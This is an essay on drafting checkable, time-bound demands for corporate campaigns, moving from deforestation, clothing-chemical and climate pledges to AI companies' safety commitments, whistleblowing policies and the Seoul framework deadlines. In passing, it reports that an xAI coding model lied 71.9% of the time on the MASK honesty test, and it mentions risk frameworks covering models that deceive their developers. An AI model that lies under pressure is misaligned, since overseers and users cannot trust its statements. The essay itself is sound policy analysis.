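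By 2018, 80 companies making about 15% of the world's clothing had joined, according to *Destination Zero*, Greenpeace's review of the campaign's first seven years. Of these, 72% reported that they had eliminated PFCs from their products, and the rest said they were making progress. Greenpeace collected the answers with a questionnaire, so they are the companies' own claims. One company put its PFC-free share at 99.75%, and a retailer reported success on all its products "except some zippers". Both fell short of complete elimination, though few customers would care about the difference. Campaigners who demand zero should therefore say in advance whether they will accept such small exceptions.

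Greenpeace announced that all 80 companies had made significant progress and that the remaining 85% of the industry was not doing enough. The 85% figure seems to include every company that hadn't signed, so it gives little information about what those companies were doing.

The 2018 survey gives only limited evidence of what the campaign achieved by 2020. Most of the companies said they had eliminated PFCs from their products, but that is a narrower goal than ending discharges of every hazardous chemical from every supplier, and the survey came too early to show whether any brand reached zero. Greenpeace could test the claims about products without asking the companies. In 2012 it had bought 14 rain jackets and pairs of trousers and found PFCs in all of them, which gave it a small baseline. A campaign with a result like this can announce at the outset that it will buy the same kinds of garment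 on the day after the deadline and publish the laboratory results.

### A promise that no company broke

The Consumer Goods Forum is an industry body with about 400 members, including many of the world's biggest retailers and manufacturers. In 2010 its board promised zero net deforestation by 2020. The world missed that goal, but it is very hard to name a company that broke the promise, even though the number and deadline make it look more precise than most corporate pledges.

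Part of the trouble is that accounts differ on who promised what. According to FoodBev, the Consumer Goods Forum pledged to mobilise its members' collective resources to "help achieve" the goal. The Forum later described the same resolution as committing members to "achieving" it in their supply chains for palm oil, soy, beef, and paper and pulp. A member could meet the first version by making some effort, but the second required it to succeed, and the board had agreed to this on behalf of hundreds of companies.

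Even the stricter reading leaves gaps. Take an invented biscuit maker that buys palm oil in 2020 from a plantation that replaced rainforest in 2012. Whether it has failed depends on several things that the promise, as the board announced it, did not settle:

- **Definition.** "Net" allows new trees to make up for lost ones. The biscuit maker could point to a planting scheme elsewhere, and nobody had said which schemes counted or whether young plantations were a fair exchange for old forest.
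- **Baseline.** Without a cut-off date, it is unclear whether oil from land cleared in 2012 is still tainted in 2020. The company could say that its suppliers have cleared nothing lately. Under the soy pact a trader couldn't use this defence.
- **Supplier data.** Outsiders might have satellite images of the plantation, but they could not connect it to the biscuits unless the company named its suppliers.
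- **Interim dates.** The company had no earlier deadline to miss, so it could spend most of the decade saying that it was on its way.

Greenpeace encountered the third gap when it asked 66 companies to disclose their suppliers of cattle, cocoa, palm oil, soy and other goods. Most of those that answered gave only partial information. Mongabay (2019) reported Greenpeace's conclusion that not one could demonstrate a "meaningful effort to eradicate deforestation from its supply chain". This finding is about what the companies could prove. Those that disclosed little may have been doing good work or bad, as may the food companies that published no progress. Other experts told Mongabay that transparency was improving and that measuring compliance needed more nuanced research. They may be right, but a campaign can't wait for that research when its deadline arrives. It can instead count a missing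 supplier list as a failure in itself, as it can a missing progress report.

The failure was public knowledge well before the deadline. Cargill said in summer 2019 that the target was unlikely to be met, and in September the research group Global Canopy said the same of the Forum as a whole in *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019). A year later the Forum launched a new initiative, explaining that its approach had not been "agile enough", according to FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020).

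Nestlé, Unilever, Walmart and Tesco were among the companies that joined the replacement, the Forest Positive Coalition of Action. Just Food's *FMCG giants try again on deforestation* lists the coalition's commodities as palm oil, soy, and paper, pulp and fibre-based packaging, but not beef, which was on the 2010 list. The first promise had never produced a separate result for each company, so members of the failed group could present themselves as leaders of the next effort, even though it appears to cover a narrower range of goods.

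### Public removal from a climate register

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UN-backed body, checks whether companies' plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions match climate science and produces a result for each company. A company can sign a letter promising to set a target, and SBTi then lists it publicly as committed. Before 2023, if the company didn't set a target, SBTi removed its name from the list without comment, so a company could get credit for a promise and later disappear from the record.

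SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) changed this with effect from 31 January 2023. A company has 24 months from signing its letter to develop and submit a target, with the deadline at the end of the month, so a letter signed on 20 July 2021 expired on 31 July 2023. Signing a second letter does not restart the clock. SBTi does not grant case-by-case extensions, but it may depart from the timetable when its technical standards for an industry are unfinished. A company that submits on time but is still waiting for approval remains "active". One that misses the deadline is labelled "Commitment Removed" until SBTi approves a target.

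The label first appeared in August 2023, after a six-month grace period. SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) calls the new rule "a major disincentive" to making promises without acting on them. Companies could avoid the rule by withdrawing before the policy took effect, and SBTi would delete them from the register as before.

The largest test came on 7 March 2024, when SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, including Microsoft, Walmart, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. Net zero means cutting emissions almost completely and taking enough carbon out of the air to balance what remains. Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies* reports that 590 companies had made such pledges, so about 41% had missed the deadline.

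Of the 239 companies that missed a deadline, 60% had already set near-term targets, which often run to 2030, according to SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024). Of the 971 companies SBTi analysed from the wider campaign, 84% had set a science-based target of some kind. A newspaper reader who saw Microsoft on a list of removed companies could easily have missed that it had an approved near-term target.

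The label mostly didn't bring companies back. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* reports that more than a year later, only 17 of the 239, or 7%, had gained approval for a net-zero target. Some of the others may have been waiting for approval, and several had found other standards. Unilever said it still aimed for net zero by 2039, under a definition that differs from SBTi's. Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble had also signed the Climate Pledge, which is more permissive about offsets. A public label has less force when a company can get a similar one elsewhere.

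The rule might still deter empty promises by companies that have not yet signed, an effect that would not show up among the 239. Judging by the available numbers, it doesn't seem to have driven serious companies away. SBTi told Trellis that net-zero submissions more than doubled in 2024, the year of the mass removal. By late August 2026, SBTi's *Target dashboard* listed 11,860 companies with approved targets and 2,440 with active commitments, and SBTi was still removing lapsed commitments once a month. This growth probably has many causes, including investor pressure, so it isn't much evidence for the rule.

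Some companies objected to how the rule worked. The meat producer JBS said that SBTi's changing requirements had "fundamentally altered the previous understandings" between them, according to Just Food's *JBS struck off SBTi climate commitment register*. JBS has a point, at least in principle, because SBTi holds every submission to its latest criteria, even if they changed after the company signed. This stops companies from locking in an outdated standard, but it also gives them an excuse. A drafter can avoid this argument by attaching a dated copy of the criteria to the demand.

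A larger limit is that SBTi's strict deadline covers only submitting a plan, which is much easier to check than carrying it out. SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here*, from June 2026, describes a "best efforts" approach to carrying out the plan, under which a company that is working to cut emissions and reports the obstacles openly can stay in the system. That may be reasonable, since much of a company's emissions lies outside its control.

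### What each device needs

| Device | What it closes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date | Disputes over whether an act came too early to count | A dated record of how things stood that day |
| Baseline | Claims of progress from an unknown starting point | A first measurement that the company can't revise |
| Interim dates | Years of "on our way" | A separate checkable step for each date |
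| Data for each site | Averages and shared blame | Outsiders able to take their own samples |
| Public removal | Promises that vanish quietly | A register that companies want to be on, and a keeper who applies the rule to all of them |

Outsiders can check the soy cut-off and the clothing data because they can examine forest and river water without the company's permission. A safety test inside an AI company often leaves nothing that outsiders can examine. Baselines are also hard to check when they measure something internal, such as how many staff work on safety. A cut-off date can still work for AI if it refers to something public, such as every model a company releases after a stated day. Interim dates and public removal transfer most easily, because they need only a document with a due date and someone to keep a list of who has published it.

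## Turning a safety goal into an action a company can take

Cut-off dates and public registers are no use until a campaign has an action to attach them to. Most AI campaigns start further back, with a worry, such as that somebody will steal a powerful model. A drafter can get from the worry to an action in four steps:

1. Name the harm: who could do what, and to whom.
2. Find the company decision that makes the harm more or less likely.
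3. Choose an action on that decision that the company can take without anyone else's agreement.
4. Ask what trace the action would leave outside the company.

If the action would leave no trace, the drafter goes back to step 3 and looks for another action. The replacement is often a proxy, a checkable action that a campaign demands because outsiders can't check the real goal. Some goals have no good proxy, but the three below each have at least a usable one.

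### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring or filters, so a criminal group might take them and use the model for cyberattacks. The company decides where to store the weights, which employees can open them and how closely to watch for an insider copying them.

Any AI company can limit access to its model weights to the staff who need it, but outsiders can't see whether it has. A statement on the company's website would show only what the company claims. A campaign could instead ask the company to hire a named security firm and publish, by a set date, the firm's signed opinion on whether only staff whose jobs require it can reach the weights of its most capable model. Outsiders could check who signed the opinion and what it covers, and a thief would learn little from it. But outsiders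 still couldn't check how carefully the firm had looked, and the company would be paying the firm for its opinion.

### A dangerous model released untested

The harm here is that the public gets a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon before anyone has tested it for that ability. The company decides when to release the model, and outsiders can see when it does. These steps lead to the demand that Google DeepMind post its test results by the day the public first gets access.

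That demand would not stop a company from posting alarming results and releasing the model anyway. A campaign that wants to prevent this needs a separate demand that the company hold back any model whose results exceed a stated level. Neither demand applies until release, and a company may use a model internally for months before that. Many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge during internal use, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, and employees may be the only people able to notice them.

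### Staff who cannot report concerns

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

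The action closest to the goal is not punishing staff who speak up, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has done so. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation.

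The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, chose a proxy when it called on companies in July 2025 to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets the minimum: the complete document, whom it protects, what wrongdoing it covers, how to report, how the company investigates, what protection staff get and when they may report outside the company. At a further level, AIWI asks for data on how well the system works. At the launch, five of the six companies in AIWI's target group had not published a policy, according to *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

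Anthropic has since published its policy. OpenAI had published one in October 2024 and released a revised version on 12 January 2026. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leadership an assessment of the older policy, but OpenAI told AIWI the revision was already under way. At that point xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still had not published theirs.

A company can meet a demand to publish its whistleblowing policy even if the policy is poor. Transformer found OpenAI's 2024 version quite general and short on specific protections. Reports also went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against them. Outsiders could make these criticisms only because OpenAI had published the policy. The Future of Life Institute handles this problem by scoring publication and quality separately. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had no public policy yet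 but had described its protections in a survey, which the institute considered under a different indicator.

Even a good policy doesn't show that staff can safely use it. In October 2026 three former OpenAI safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had used pretexts to fire them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published policy which account is right.

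### Four kinds of action

| Kind of action | Example | Ease of checking | Cost to the company | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish something | Post the whistleblowing policy | High: anyone can load the page | Usually low | Often distant |
| Follow a process | Have outside experts test each model before release | Medium: the experts have to confirm it | Staff and time before every release | Medium: a company can do it badly |
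| Reach a result | Let nobody steal the weights | Often low: a thief may leave no sign | Open-ended | As close as possible |
| Refrain from something | Don't punish staff who raise concerns | Low if the act is private, high if it is public | Small for most staff disputes, very large for a delayed release | Close |

The table suggests that demands closer to the goal are harder to check, but some results are easy to check. If a company promises to mark every image its model makes, anyone can generate an image and look for the mark. Outsiders can also check a promise not to release a model, because they would see the release. When an action is private, a drafter can also ask the company to publish something about it, as AIWI did with its two levels. Data on how many reports staff made and what became of them would be closer to the goal than the policy alone, though the company would still be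 counting the reports itself.

Johnston has warned that campaigns can easily lead companies to focus on looking better rather than being better, and publishing is also the action most open to this problem. He also warns against punishing companies for partial progress. One campaign against AI companies' safety frameworks ran advertisements quoting company leaders' admissions that things could go catastrophically wrong, and Johnston thought this might teach executives to say less. If campaigners use the first published whistleblowing policy mainly to attack the company that published it, other companies have a reason to keep theirs private. It seems better to credit the company for publishing and then demand that it fix the policy's weaknesses.

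### The White House pledges, scored

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary pledges at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies were to keep the pledges until regulations covered the same issues. Most of the pledges have neither a deadline nor a definition of success.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight pledges. The researchers split the pledges into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about part of a pledge. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

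The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each pledge varied even more:

| Pledge | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information | 4 | 53% |
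| Attack own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper treats the software company Palantir in two ways. Its abstract gives 17% and counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. Its detailed results give 23%, because the scorers awarded Palantir all three points by default, as it didn't seem to develop frontier models. Without Palantir, the figure would be 18%. Default points also inflate the 92% for marking, since half the companies made no audio or image models. The other half averaged 84%.

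### What a zero means

A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what the indicator describes. Like a "Not Reporting" entry on ChickenWatch, it doesn't prove that the company broke its pledge. Nvidia, for example, sells services for detecting insider threats but scored zero for having a detection programme because it hadn't clearly disclosed that it used one itself, though it may well have done so.

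Except in the pledge on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that a company may have security reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. They argue that public documents are still a fair basis for scoring because the companies made the pledges in public and say they support transparency. This is reasonable for an index, but a campaign can use a score of zero to accuse a company of a breach only if its demand required the company to publish the evidence.

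A score of one is also weak evidence that a company kept a pledge. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining the same government-run consortium.

### One pledge split into three

Splitting a pledge into separate questions can lose part of it, as the pledge on model weights shows. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies pledged to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as core intellectual property. Wang and colleagues turned this into three questions: whether the company has security controls specific to the weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services, and whether it limits access to the weights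 to the staff who need it.

These are much easier to answer than whether a company has invested enough in security, but they leave out several things:

- **Quality.** The pledge calls for a "robust" insider programme and an "appropriately secure" environment. A yes-or-no question gives a weak programme the same point as a strong one.
- **Comparison.** The insider programme had to match the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. None of the questions covers this.
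- **Scope.** The researchers scored each company's flagship model. Meta's was Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had published for anyone to download, so its zero says little about how it guards unreleased weights.
- **Importance.** Every indicator counts equally towards the overall score, so a company could fail all three questions on weights and still score 90%.

Splitting another pledge changed what it required. The companies had agreed either to set up rewards for outsiders who report flaws or to include AI systems in their existing reward schemes. The researchers scored these as two separate points. Adobe had added its AI products to an existing scheme and received 50%, though on a plain reading it had kept the pledge. Counting either option as enough would raise the average on this pledge from 34% to 50%. A drafter who splits a demand should therefore check that the parts together require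 no more and no less than the original.

### Three recommendations as drafting rules

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek such pledges. Campaigners can use them too, with some adjustments.

A pledge should be precise about its goal and the evidence that would show success. Microsoft and Nvidia both published results of safety tests but got no point for public reporting, because the tests didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon described how people had attacked its models to find flaws but not what they found. The White House text mentions "areas such as dangerous capabilities" and lets companies withhold anything it would be irresponsible to publish, so all three could reasonably think they had complied. A precise demand would name the risks to test for and require companies to publish the results.

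The problem continued after the White House pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

Drafters can test whether a demand is precise by making up a company's response and asking two people to judge separately whether it meets the demand. Wang's two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, largely because the pledges were ambiguous. Precision can also make a demand needlessly hard to meet. For example, no company earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers judged that it covered the technology's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact.

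A pledge should fit a particular company or a particular role in the industry. Palantir's default points are an example of what happens when it doesn't. A campaign that names one company has mostly done this already, but it still has to check that the company does the activity the pledge covers. A campaign doesn't need to write a new demand for each company. AIWI could use the same wording for all its targets because each of them has staff who might need to report something.

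The public should be able to check whether a company has done what it promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, stating what they did about each part. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside its actions. But companies can overstate what they did. Meta counted releasing material to everyone as keeping its pledge to share information with other companies and governments, and Salesforce took credit for a reward scheme without saying that it covered its own AI. A campaign should therefore ask for both the report and the evidence behind each entry.

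How much evidence a company can safely publish depends on the subject. Full details of how it protects its model weights, for example, would help thieves. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points on weights, so the others could probably have published more.

The report would also help show whether a pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, part of their score reflects what they would have done anyway. A campaign can reduce this uncertainty by recording what the company publishes before it makes a pledge.

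### What one company can do alone

There is a good case for demanding only what a company can deliver by itself. A restaurant chain can blame its suppliers for a missed commitment, and soy traders that acted together faced a competition complaint. Wang and colleagues also expect voluntary measures to succeed less often when they need coordinated action, because such measures are less likely to move markets or reorganise supply chains. Each extra part makes a demand harder to deliver, as the chicken pledge showed.

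Johnston used similar reasoning to choose a company to target. The effort needed to win probably grows with the size of the target, so he began with Cognition, which he thought was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal groups had started with local restaurants that served foie gras and worked their way up to McDonald's.

One objection is that this method selects for easy demands. AIWI said that publishing a whistleblowing policy should cause companies "no major workload", which helps explain why some agreed and why the result is limited. In Wang's data, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but those descriptions also help sell the models. A company acting alone would lose most and achieve least by pursuing some of the most important goals, such as slowing a race to release new models.

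The objection is right that campaigns will tend to drift towards what companies don't mind doing. Drafters can resist this by looking for actions that a few companies have taken and most have not. Demanding something every company already does is wasted effort, and a demand that no company has met may be impossible or badly worded. For example, by the end of 2024 only five of the 16 companies had published safety tests for severe risks, and only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme. A drafter would need to update these counts before using them.

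When a goal needs several companies to act, a campaign can ask one of them for a conditional promise, such as to delay a release if two named rivals do the same. The company can publish this alone, and campaigners can then take it to the rivals. But the promise would require nothing of the company until the rivals agreed. A lawyer should also check it against competition law first.

Companies also sometimes copy each other without a formal condition. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving external evaluators more access. Within weeks, Balesni warned that OpenAI might use the three firings as an excuse to cut ties with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. KJZZ reported that OpenAI said publicly it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

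## Choosing a calendar deadline

A campaign has to say when the action it demands is due. At the UK's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers try their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Neither account gives a due date, so the three companies could say that access was still on its way. A campaign can avoid this by setting a fixed date, a period that starts with a specified event, or a recurring deadline.

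### Three kinds of deadline

A fixed date is the easiest kind of deadline to publicise. Every company has the same deadline, and journalists can plan to write about it. But a company that joins late gets less time than the others, and once the date has passed it puts no further pressure on anyone.

A deadline set as a period after signing, like SBTi's 24 months for submitting a climate target, treats late joiners fairly. The difficulty is proving when the period began, especially if it began with an event inside the company. Laws on reporting AI incidents have this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours, but outsiders rarely know when a company discovered something. New York's period also starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief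 that an incident occurred, so the company can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. Campaigners can't inspect internal records, so they should count from a public event, such as the company's announcement of its pledge.

A recurring deadline falls due each time a specified event happens, as in a demand that Google DeepMind post its test results by the day each new model becomes available to the public. It works however fast the company releases models, but it requires an agreed definition of "release", which was missing in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also suits only actions that a company can repeat each time, which rules out rebuilding a security system.

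### The Seoul deadline

Governments set the best-documented deadline in AI safety by naming an upcoming summit instead of its date. On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Each company was to publish a safety framework about severe risks, showing how it was keeping the commitments, "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents.

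The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the companies had nearly nine months. Because the clause named an event instead of a date, postponing the summit would have postponed the deadline. In its closing announcement, the UK government said that companies would publish "ahead of" the summit. A framework published on the opening day would be on time under the clause but late under the announcement. Giving the deadline as "9 February 2025" would have removed this ambiguity.

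According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added more signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. In all, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia have joined the original sixteen companies. A company that signed in that last week could hardly have written a serious framework before the summit. A deadline set a fixed number of months after each company signed would have suited late signatories better.

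### Who published

The Midas Project (2025) graded the original sixteen companies on its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results on 19 February. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

These grades combine two questions, whether a company published a framework and whether the framework was any good. Meta, for example, had published one. A list kept by the evaluator METR, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, answers only the first question. In early 2025 the original signatories stood like this:

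| What they had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft | xAI |
| Something related | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

So nine of the sixteen had published by a strict count, or ten if a draft is enough. By December 2025 METR had reclassified only one of these companies, xAI, which had replaced its draft. None of the six in the bottom two rows had published in the ten months since the deadline. Among the later signatories, Nvidia had published by then, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

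The most recent check, by the Future of Life Institute, covers fewer companies and doesn't grade Inflection AI or the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, and found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The deadline seems to have stopped influencing the companies that missed it as soon as it passed.

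### The date xAI set itself

xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, published its draft on the opening day in Paris. In these eight pages xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the policy to apply to future models "not currently in development", which excluded every model it already had. The limits on dangerous abilities were mostly placeholders. For a test of practical virology skills, the threshold was "X%", with 15% as an example. xAI said that it would set the real numbers in a later version, and that it planned to release an update "within three months".

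Three months from 10 February is 10 May. On 13 May The Midas Project pointed out that the day had passed, and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that xAI had not acknowledged the deadline on its official channels. The news site Dataconomy repeated the charge the next day (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). But neither article mentions that xAI had reissued the draft on 20 February with the same sentence in it. Counting from that version, the company had until 20 May, so the accusation was a week early.

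Which of the two possible deadlines applied stopped mattering when xAI missed the later one too. xAI dated its final version 20 August 2025, 102 days after the first and 92 days after the second. Even so, during that week a company could have used the uncertainty to embarrass its critics. The critics' accounts also contain mistakes. Wiggers placed the February draft at the Seoul summit, which had happened nine months earlier. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's 2026 review for The Midas Project, put the final version six months past xAI's self-imposed deadline. It came six months after the Paris summit, but only about three months after that deadline. A campaign can prevent such mistakes by publishing a short timeline with a saved copy of each document.

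During the delay, xAI launched an important model, Grok 4, in July and published its first model card only in August, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* by AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI developers. AI Lab Watch also found that the final framework had dropped the draft's thresholds for dangerous abilities. xAI committed to releasing only models that lied less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. About a week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Gallagher reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

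xAI did better with a legal deadline. On 30 December 2025, two days before a California law on frontier AI took effect, xAI issued a new framework that it said complied with the law. xAI replaced that one with a version effective from 30 June 2026. Anthropic also published a compliance document shortly before the law took effect, though Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy. A penalty seems to help with punctuality, but it didn't make Anthropic's document more demanding.

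### What the date achieved

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so the deadline can account for at most seven of the ten. It probably prompted several of those. Meta's framework and a revised one from Google appeared in the last days before the summit, and xAI's draft appeared on its first day. In August 2024 METR had compared three companies' frameworks, and by the following March, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Some of them might have published eventually anyway, but without a deadline it seems unlikely that so many would have done so in the same fortnight.

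The Midas Project credited several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. But it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete in every company's policy. They fell short of the Seoul text, which defined a threshold as a level at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and added that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached it. This is impossible if the threshold is written as "X%".

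Companies met the date more often than the standard because anyone could see on 10 February whether a company had posted a document, while judging the thresholds took expertise and the companies could always dispute the verdict. A campaign can narrow the gap by also requiring, by the same date, that the document not be marked as a draft, that it apply to the models the company already offers, and that it give a figure wherever it promises a numerical limit. A reader could check all three requirements in ten minutes, and xAI would have failed them all on 10 February 2025.

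The single deadline also covered only the policy in force on that date. Anthropic has issued seven new versions of its framework since then, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and the February 2026 version dropped the company's core commitment to pause. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach if they explained the changes publicly. So a deadline for publishing a policy also needs a recurring deadline for revisions, such as requiring the company to post each one, with the old version and the reasons for the change, 30 days before it takes effect.

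### How fast the field moves

Nine months is a short time for a chicken farmer but a long one for an AI company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. By its count the lead on that index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader kept the top place for about seven weeks. That gives a rough idea of what happens while a campaign waits:

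- February 2024 to June 2026 is about 28 months, or 122 weeks
- 122 weeks ÷ 17 changes = one change every 7.2 weeks
- 52 weeks ÷ 7.2 = about 7 changes in a year

A 12-month deadline would span about eight leading models, counting the one in the lead on the day of the pledge. The 38-week Seoul deadline would have spanned about six, and SBTi's 24-month deadline would span about fifteen.

These figures are averages, and a new leader may be only slightly ahead of the old one. The count also covers the whole industry, so any one company will usually release fewer than eight leading models in a year. For a demand on a single company, it makes more sense to count that company's own releases over the past year. But if the worry is that somebody will release a dangerous model before the safeguards exist, the relevant count is all the models released in the meantime, and a year is enough time for quite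 a few.

### What long and short deadlines cost

A long deadline is easier for a company to accept, partly because the executives who accept it may not be there when it comes due. It also gives the company time to do real work. But in the meantime the company releases models under the old arrangements, and for months outsiders can't tell whether work has started.

A short deadline limits how many models the company can release before it, but the company may refuse the deadline or do flimsy work to meet it. Flimsy work is a particular risk with security, because outsiders can see only the announcement. In its February draft, xAI said that it intended to implement security good enough to stop a motivated criminal group or other non-state actor from stealing Grok. In August it said that it had done so, in almost the same words and without supporting evidence. AI Lab Watch thought the claim implausible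 and noted that, a week later, Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. That incident doesn't show that anyone could have taken the model's weights, but it does make it harder to believe that xAI reached this level of security in six months.

A long deadline doesn't guarantee good work either. xAI had nearly nine months to write a framework, which was plenty of time because three of the signatories already had one it could use as an example, yet it still had placeholders at the deadline. It seems more likely to have started late than to have run out of time.

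### Reports along the way

The Seoul text did not call for a progress report between the signing and the summit. The UK government's announcement quotes Reid Hoffman, Inflection AI's co-founder, as saying "We look forward to discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. In December 2025, METR still listed Inflection AI among the companies without a framework. A progress report due in November 2024 would have given outsiders three months' warning, or at least a missed deadline to ask about.

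Interim reports matter more when staff change. The person who negotiated a pledge knows what it was supposed to mean and has some reputation at stake. A successor may not have read it. There is no good record of how many people behind the Seoul pledges have since left their companies, but safety staff do leave, and not always by choice, as the firings at OpenAI showed. A campaign should ask for reports from whoever holds the job at the time. It should require each report, which need only be a page long, to name the executive now responsible, list what the company has finished and confirm that the final date stands. The campaign can then find out before the due date if a new executive wants to abandon the pledge.

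The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets tighter deadlines for serious incidents. A company sends its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and then an update every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. These reports go to the authorities, so a campaign that borrowed the timetable would have to ask for public reports.

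### A rule for setting the date

A reasonable rule is to estimate how long a willing company would need for the action, add a few weeks, and require a public interim step if the total exceeds three months. The lead on Epoch AI's index can change about twice in that time. The best evidence for the estimate is how long another company took, or what the target itself has promised. xAI, for example, thought three months was enough to turn its placeholders into a policy.

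| Action | Deadline | Interim step |
|---|---|---|
| Post a document that already exists, such as a whistleblowing policy | 2 to 4 weeks after the demand | None |
| Write and post a new safety framework | 3 months | Optional outline after 6 weeks |
| Post safety test results | Day of first public access, for every release | None |
| Give a named external evaluator access to models | 3 to 6 months | Signed agreement within 2 months |
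| Build a new security system for model weights | 12 to 18 months | A public report every 3 months |

These periods are estimates, and the last two are the least certain. Campaigners should check them with people who have done the work, ideally former employees of a similar company. If the company says it needs longer, the campaign can ask which step takes the extra time and set an interim deadline for that step.

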